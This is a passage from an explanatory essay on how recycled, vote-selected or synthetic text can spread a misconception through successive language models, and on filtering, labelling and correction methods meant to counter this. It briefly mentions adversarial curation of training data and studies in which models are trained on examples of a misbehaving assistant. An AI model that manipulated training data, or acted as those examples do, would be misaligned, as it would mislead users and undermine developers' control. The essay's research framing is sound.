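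In the car example, dividing the equation for 45 by the equation for 40 cancels the denominators, so each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer, 45, by the same number. If 30% of explanations say 45, and people find them persuasive enough to multiply the odds by 1.5, the odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43, and rise to 0.64, 0.96 and 1.45. The wrong answer's share rises from 30% to 39%, 49% and 59% over the three rounds.

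Ferbach and colleagues also show that this process is equivalent to RLHF, which trains models on human approval. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and each extra round of selection has the same effect as weakening that penalty. A forum could therefore push later models towards persuasive answers even if no developer trained them for approval.

The experiments used images instead of text. In each round, the model generated 50,000 small pictures, and an image-classifying program selected 2,500 of them in place of human judges. When the program was set to favour aeroplanes, they came to dominate the pictures within ten rounds. The team then set it to favour any picture it could classify confidently. This rule favoured no particular subject, but the mix of subjects still became increasingly uneven. Similarly, voters who reward clear writing might change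 which answers survive, even if they don't favour any particular answer.

### Why the example is worse than reality

The example assumes that no fresh human text enters the training data. Ferbach and colleagues also analysed the case where the selected output makes up only part of the data. The table applies their equation to the car, assuming that 30% of the human explanations are always wrong.

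| Round | Selected output only | Half human text | 90% human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| 2 | 49% | 37% | 31% |
| 3 | 59% | 38% | 31% |
| Long run | 100% | 40% | 31% |

The last column is the closest to a recent web crawl, about a tenth of which is machine-written. At that level, selection barely matters. It would matter more on sites with a larger machine-written share. The table also treats human text as unaffected, but selection would matter more if people who learned the wrong method from a chatbot began to write it themselves.

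People also choose between a few answers rather than a huge number. If they pick from pairs, with the same preference for the wrong answer, the wrong answer's share reaches 43% after three rounds instead of 59%. When human text is mixed in, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the original data if the selected output makes up less than 1/*K* of the total, where *K* is the number of candidates (so less than a quarter with four candidates).

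Some readers also check the explanations. Suppose that readers who don't check approve 60% of the wrong explanations and 40% of the right ones, while those who check approve all the right ones and none of the wrong ones. The wrong answer loses its advantage once one reader in six checks. If a quarter check, the odds of the wrong answer fall by nearly a fifth each round.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that each model is no more accurate than the text its predecessor produced. Developers improve their models in other ways, and newer models make fewer mistakes, so the explanations people copy from them should be right more often. The example applies best where a misconception is hard to detect and later training doesn't correct it.

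The outlook is worse if people's preferences drift towards whatever the model produces, a case Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Without outside data, the process can then settle on any of several outcomes, and an answer that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and people's preferences eventually takes over. If students see 45 in most explanations, they may come to expect it and reject 40.

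If every round includes enough outside data, the long-run outcome is the same whatever the starting point. Wei and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with image models and with GPT-2 trained on news articles, but they did not study explanations or measure how quickly people's tastes change.

Outside data may be less effective when people deliberately manipulate which examples are selected for training. In the image experiments of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from this manipulation. An organised group that upvotes false product advice might have a similar effect on a model trained on text, though this is only an analogy.

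### Text that developers generate on purpose

When a crawler picks up machine-written posts by accident, a developer may not know which model wrote them, what the prompt was or whether anybody checked them. When developers generate training text deliberately, they decide all of this, as well as how much of the text to use. Accidental recycling is therefore harder to control, but deliberate generation can add far more machine-written text to a single model's training data.

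Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens, to find out when synthetic text helps. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral to produce three kinds of text: web pages rewritten in the style of a source like Wikipedia, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters based on topics found in web pages. They mixed each kind with ordinary pages from Common Crawl and measured the trained models' loss on text from other sources.

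| Training text | Result compared with ordinary web pages |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No clear improvement |
| One third rewritten pages | Same loss with 5–10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| Synthetic textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| Two thirds synthetic textbooks | Higher loss |
| One third synthetic textbooks | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

Rewritten pages worked best when they made up about 30% of the training data. A more capable rewriting model didn't necessarily produce better training text than one with about 8 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed. Training on rewritten text didn't cause the predicted decline, but mixtures with synthetic textbooks showed some of the predicted patterns. Rewriting starts from a different human page each time, which probably helps preserve variety.

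The ordinary pages in this comparison came from an unfiltered crawl, so part of the benefit of rewriting may come from removing junk. If so, rewriting would help less with data that a developer had already filtered well. The study also covers only one round, so it can't show what would happen if the new models rewrote the web to train later models.

### Does rewriting preserve the mistake?

Kang and colleagues mainly measured loss, so their results don't show whether rewriting makes explanations more or less accurate. Their prompts for the Wikipedia-like version asked for clear, coherent and well-structured English. A model following these prompts could turn "its 45, both speeds count the same" into a polished paragraph explaining that the average speed is 45 km/h because the two distances are equal. The rewrite would keep the mistake but remove the careless spelling that might have led a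 reader to doubt the explanation or a filter to reject it.

The change of style could also affect what the next model learns, since models favoured the more formal version in the experiment with conflicting biographies. If a developer produces both a Wikipedia-like version and a question-and-answer version of the same page, one mistake can appear in two differently worded texts.

On the other hand, a capable model might notice the mistake and correct it, particularly on a question as well known as this one. It might also introduce a mistake into a correct explanation. If a share *w* of the original explanations is wrong, and rewriting corrects a fraction *c* of those but spoils a fraction *e* of the right ones, the new share is

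$$w' = w(1-c) + (1-w)e$$

Suppose 10% of the explanations are wrong before rewriting. If rewriting spoils 2% of the right ones, it has to correct 18% of the wrong ones to keep the total number of mistakes from rising. The rarer the original mistakes are, the more easily new ones outnumber the corrections.

Nobody seems to have measured *c* and *e* for real forum explanations. Researchers could do so using the same expert-marked explanations that could test a quality filter. They could have a model rewrite the explanations with a typical prompt, then ask the experts to mark the results, again counting misconceptions separately from slips.

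## What works better than counting votes?

A developer has to find a wrong explanation before removing or correcting it, and votes and quality scores are bad at identifying wrong explanations. Other methods rely on a known answer, a check of every step, a label on the text, or a correct explanation to set beside the wrong one.

| Method | What it needs | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
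| Check the final answer | The right answer | Remove explanations that end in a wrong answer | Bad reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| Check every step | A reliable checker | Remove bad reasoning whatever the answer | Plausible steps that fool the checker |
| Put a correction straight after each mistake | The place where the reasoning goes wrong | Teach a model to recover from its own errors | Mistakes nobody noticed |
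| Label the source | A web address | Steer a model towards useful sites | Right and wrong replies on the same site |
| Label the claim as false | A verdict on each claim | Very little in fine-tuning tests | Most of the harm |
| Train the model to avoid wrong explanations | A right and a wrong answer to each question | Make a particular mistake less likely | Bad reasoning that ends in the right answer |

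Researchers have tested these methods mostly on synthetic text or in fine-tuning, so how well they would work on forum posts in pretraining is largely a guess.

### Checking the final answer

If a developer knows the right answer, a program can discard every explanation with a different answer. That removes the car explanations that give 45 km/h, but it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach 40. Suppose someone writes that the car spends two thirds of its time at the lower speed, so its average is two thirds of the higher speed, or 40 km/h. The premise is true and the answer is right, but the rule works only when one speed is twice the other. At 20 and 60 km/h, the car spends three quarters of its time at the lower speed, and the same argument gives 45 instead of 30.

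How much invalid reasoning passes an answer check depends on how often it reaches the right answer. If 30% of explanations are invalid and a tenth of those reach the right answer, about 4% of the explanations that pass are invalid. With four-option multiple-choice questions, perhaps a quarter of the invalid explanations would reach the right answer by luck, and the invalid share of those that pass would rise to about 10%.

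In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of filter improves training data for reasoning models. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 solutions to mathematics problems, filtered them in several ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 31,600 of the solutions that passed each filter.

| Solutions used | Mathematics tests | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6 | 41.9 |
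| A random half | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| The shortest | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Those that passed a check by a GPT model | 61.4 | 40.0 |

Checking correctness did worse than keeping a random half of the solutions, which is the fair comparison because both sets are the same size. For programming and science, the best filters didn't check correctness, and no filter was clearly better than keeping everything. The team left answer filtering out of its final recipe.

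In an earlier dataset, verifying the answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1 to 64.5. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for Python solutions. A model trained on solutions that had passed scored 36.0 on one programming benchmark, while a model trained on a random sample of the same size scored 38.5. The tests may have been faulty, in which case the filter would have removed good code.

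These results are less surprising given how much models gain from training on a capable model's wrong solutions. A filter may also remove too many solutions to hard problems, and Guha and colleagues found that harder questions made better training data. As in the earlier fine-tuning studies, though, average scores provide little evidence about popular misconceptions.

### Checking every step

A step checker could catch the "two thirds" argument as well as the usual one for 45 without knowing the answer, but it has to be very reliable. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tried one on iGSM, the generated word problems that Puduppully and colleagues also used. Their model had trained only on correct solutions, and its usual mistake was to start calculating a quantity before it had the numbers it needed. They added a small detector that used the model's internal activity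 to flag such steps. When a step was flagged, the model went back to the end of the previous sentence and tried again, up to ten times per solution.

The detector was 99% accurate, yet it raised the model's accuracy on problems with 23 operations only from about 78% to 80%. The 99% covers all the quantities the model could have named next. Of the wrong quantities the model actually named, the detector recognised only about 60%. Presumably a detector built on the same model often makes the same mistakes. A perfect detector, which was possible because a program had generated the problems, helped much more.

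Ye and colleagues used the detector while the model was writing, not to select training data. Suppose a checker with similar error rates, catching 60% of wrong steps and wrongly flagging 1% of right ones, filtered a set of 20-step explanations, 10% of which contain one wrong step. The share of wrong explanations would fall to about 4%, but the filter would also discard 18% of the correct ones. Current models are far better at mathematics than that model and would surely catch the mistake about the car. Missed mistakes are a more serious problem when the checking model shares the misconception.

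### Putting the correction straight after the mistake

The same team also tried keeping mistakes in the training text and correcting them immediately. At the start of each sentence in a solution, a program had a set probability of inserting the beginning of a wrong step, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. The team pretrained models from scratch on this text with the same number of tokens as for error-free solutions, so the models saw fewer problems. Training problems had at most 15 operations. The table shows accuracy on problems with 23 operations, in the version that puts the question first.

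| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 78.3% |
| Corrected false starts, 20% probability | 88.3% |
| Corrected false starts, 50% probability | 94.5% |
| Correct solutions, then light fine-tuning on false starts (20%) | 59.4–78.3% |
| Correct solutions, then full training on as much text again with false starts (20%) | 88.6% |

The light fine-tuning with LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters, never beat the original model on these problems, so learning to recover from errors seems to require extensive training.

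Even when trained with false starts at 20%, the model made fewer than 0.3 errors per problem. A correct step was still the most likely continuation because the program picked the wrong steps at random. If every false start were the same misconception, a model might well write it often, even if it then corrected itself.

Real mistakes with corrections are hard to collect, so the team also tried an easier substitute. They took a step from later in the solution and inserted it too early, as a false start. Doing this with a probability of 10% raised accuracy to 88.3%, but accuracy fell to 54.7% when the probability was 50%.

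Forum threads differ from this data in several ways. Ye and colleagues point out that people who notice an error while writing usually delete it, so the web contains few mistakes followed immediately by corrections. On a forum, the reply that gives 45 reaches its conclusion without a correction, and the objection may come many comments later or be on a part of the page that the crawler drops. The objection may also be wrong. A model could rewrite such a thread to put the correction directly after the false premise, but the experiment did not test rewritten web text.

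### Labelling the source

A label could be easier to add than a correction. In another *Physics of Language Models* paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and measured how many bits of information the models stored. An eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so each rarely appeared.

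The junk cut the models' capacity for the useful biographies by a factor of up to 20, although each useful fact appeared as often as before. Adding a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two, even though nobody told the models what the token meant. With the token and 300 appearances per person instead of 100, the models did as well as they had with 100 and no junk. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org before each web page would work the same way.

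That is encouraging, but the junk was irrelevant rather than false, and it never contradicted the useful text. Junk that described the same 1,000 people over and over did no harm, which suggests that the damage came from the number of different facts. A popular misconception is a single short rule that appears many times, so it takes up very little capacity, and it is a problem because it is wrong.

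A domain name also can't help a model learn which of two replies about the car in the same forum thread to trust, though it would help the model learn that a physics department's pages are more reliable than a forum's.

### Labelling a claim as false

*Negation Neglect* (2026) tested a more explicit label. The researchers invented six false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that presented each claim as true. They then opened and closed each document with several sentences warning that the story was false. For each claim, they fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, and asked it 50 questions to see how often it treated the claim as true.

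This "belief rate" averaged 2.5% before fine-tuning and 88.6% afterwards. Without warnings it was 92.4%, so the warnings made little difference. Repeating the warnings around every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't solve the problem, and describing the claim as fiction or as having a 3% chance of being true didn't either.

The model could interpret the warnings correctly. When the researchers put the same documents in its prompt instead of training it on them, the belief rate was only 15.3%. Wrong answers in a prompt can even help. *No Need for Explanations* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) found that models did better at mathematics when the prompt showed wrong answers without explaining the mistakes than when it included the explanations.

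Two changes to the training documents helped. Stating what really happened (the American sprinter Noah Lyles won) lowered the belief rate to 39.9%. Writing the denial into the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", lowered it to 0% for one claim and 7% for another.

The training loss may explain the difference. A document with a warning still contains the sentence "Ed Sheeran won", and training lowers the loss by making that sentence more likely. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the documents along with extra examples that kept it from accepting the claim. It predicted the documents exactly as well as a model that had accepted the claim, so the loss did not favor disbelief. When they removed the extra examples and continued training, belief quickly returned.

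The online essay *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting* describes this as a failure to learn a condition, because the model learns the text but not when it applies. The essay also notes that warnings work somewhat better for behaviour. When the researchers attached warnings to examples of a misbehaving assistant, the model misbehaved less than when it was trained on the examples without warnings, but more than when it was trained on good examples.

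A serious objection to applying this to pretraining is that each model trained on many documents about a single claim, with little else to contradict them, whereas pretraining mixes everything together. Models trained on the Harry Potter novels, for example, don't treat Hogwarts as real. But plenty of other text describes those novels as fiction, while a forum misconception may have only one comment disputing it.

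If pretraining works similarly, keeping a wrong reply with a comment saying "this is wrong" won't do much good. A comment that gives the correct answer, 40 km/h, and explains why should help more. It would be safer still to rewrite the exchange as "The average isn't 45 km/h, because the car spends twice as long at the lower speed". This fits the success of the corrected false starts, which stopped before reaching a conclusion and always led straight into the right step.

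### Correcting the text itself

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared false posts with corrected versions. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action over the fires, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, the corrected versions, or neutral text. The posts made up under 2% of the training tokens.

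When asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, the models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. The experiment tested only one claim, with three training runs per condition, but it is unusual because it used misinformation that people really posted.

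The researchers also varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that combined the correct number, 24, with the false phrase "arrests for arson" still led to false claims about arrests in 58% of answers. Passages that gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly led to no such claims. A correction therefore has to fix the premise. In the car example, changing 45 to 40 but leaving "both speeds count equally" would correct the answer but keep the misconception.

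Correcting a model after it has learned something false may be harder. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then trained it on the true ones. It then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. They also tested it with a game. A program asked the model yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and used its replies to pick a capital from eight options. The pick was right 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

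This doesn't show that the false belief survived, because the model picked the false capital in the game on only 25 of 825 boards. Its replies had become nearly useless, so the two rounds of training seem to have damaged its ability to answer that kind of question. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Late correction may therefore work reasonably well for ordinary web mistakes, but a direct question is a poor way to check whether it worked.

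### Using wrong explanations as examples to avoid

All the training so far makes the text it uses more likely, whatever labels come with it. *Preference optimisation* can make a wrong explanation less likely. In a common version, the model trains on pairs of a right solution *y*⁺ and a wrong solution *y*⁻ to the same problem, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

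Here π_θ is the probability the model now assigns to a solution, and π_ref is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from where it started. The loss falls as the right solution gains probability relative to the wrong one.

Most wrong solutions are too obviously wrong to be useful, because a model can learn to avoid bad formatting or an obvious slip without learning much about reasoning. So Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to make convincing mistakes. It earned the highest reward for a well-formatted solution with a wrong answer, plus bonuses if two other models rated the reasoning highly. In one example, its wrong solution got a quality score of 3.34, compared with 3.21 for the correct solution and −3.13 for an ordinary wrong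 one.

The team then used these solutions as the wrong example in each pair for three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose by about 2 points, which is a small gain, but the convincing mistakes were the only kind of wrong example that consistently improved on reinforcement learning alone for all three models.

This is probably the best use for a mistaken rationale, provided that someone knows it is mistaken. Forums naturally pair right and wrong replies, but a developer who used votes to choose the right one could teach a popular misconception more strongly than ordinary training would. Di and colleagues used problems with known answers, so their method has the same weakness as answer checking: it could treat a bad argument for the correct answer, 40, as a good example.

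The generated mistakes also need careful handling because they are designed to be persuasive. If somebody posts them online without the correct solutions, a later crawl could collect them as ordinary explanations. *Negation Neglect* suggests that a warning at the top of the page would not be enough.
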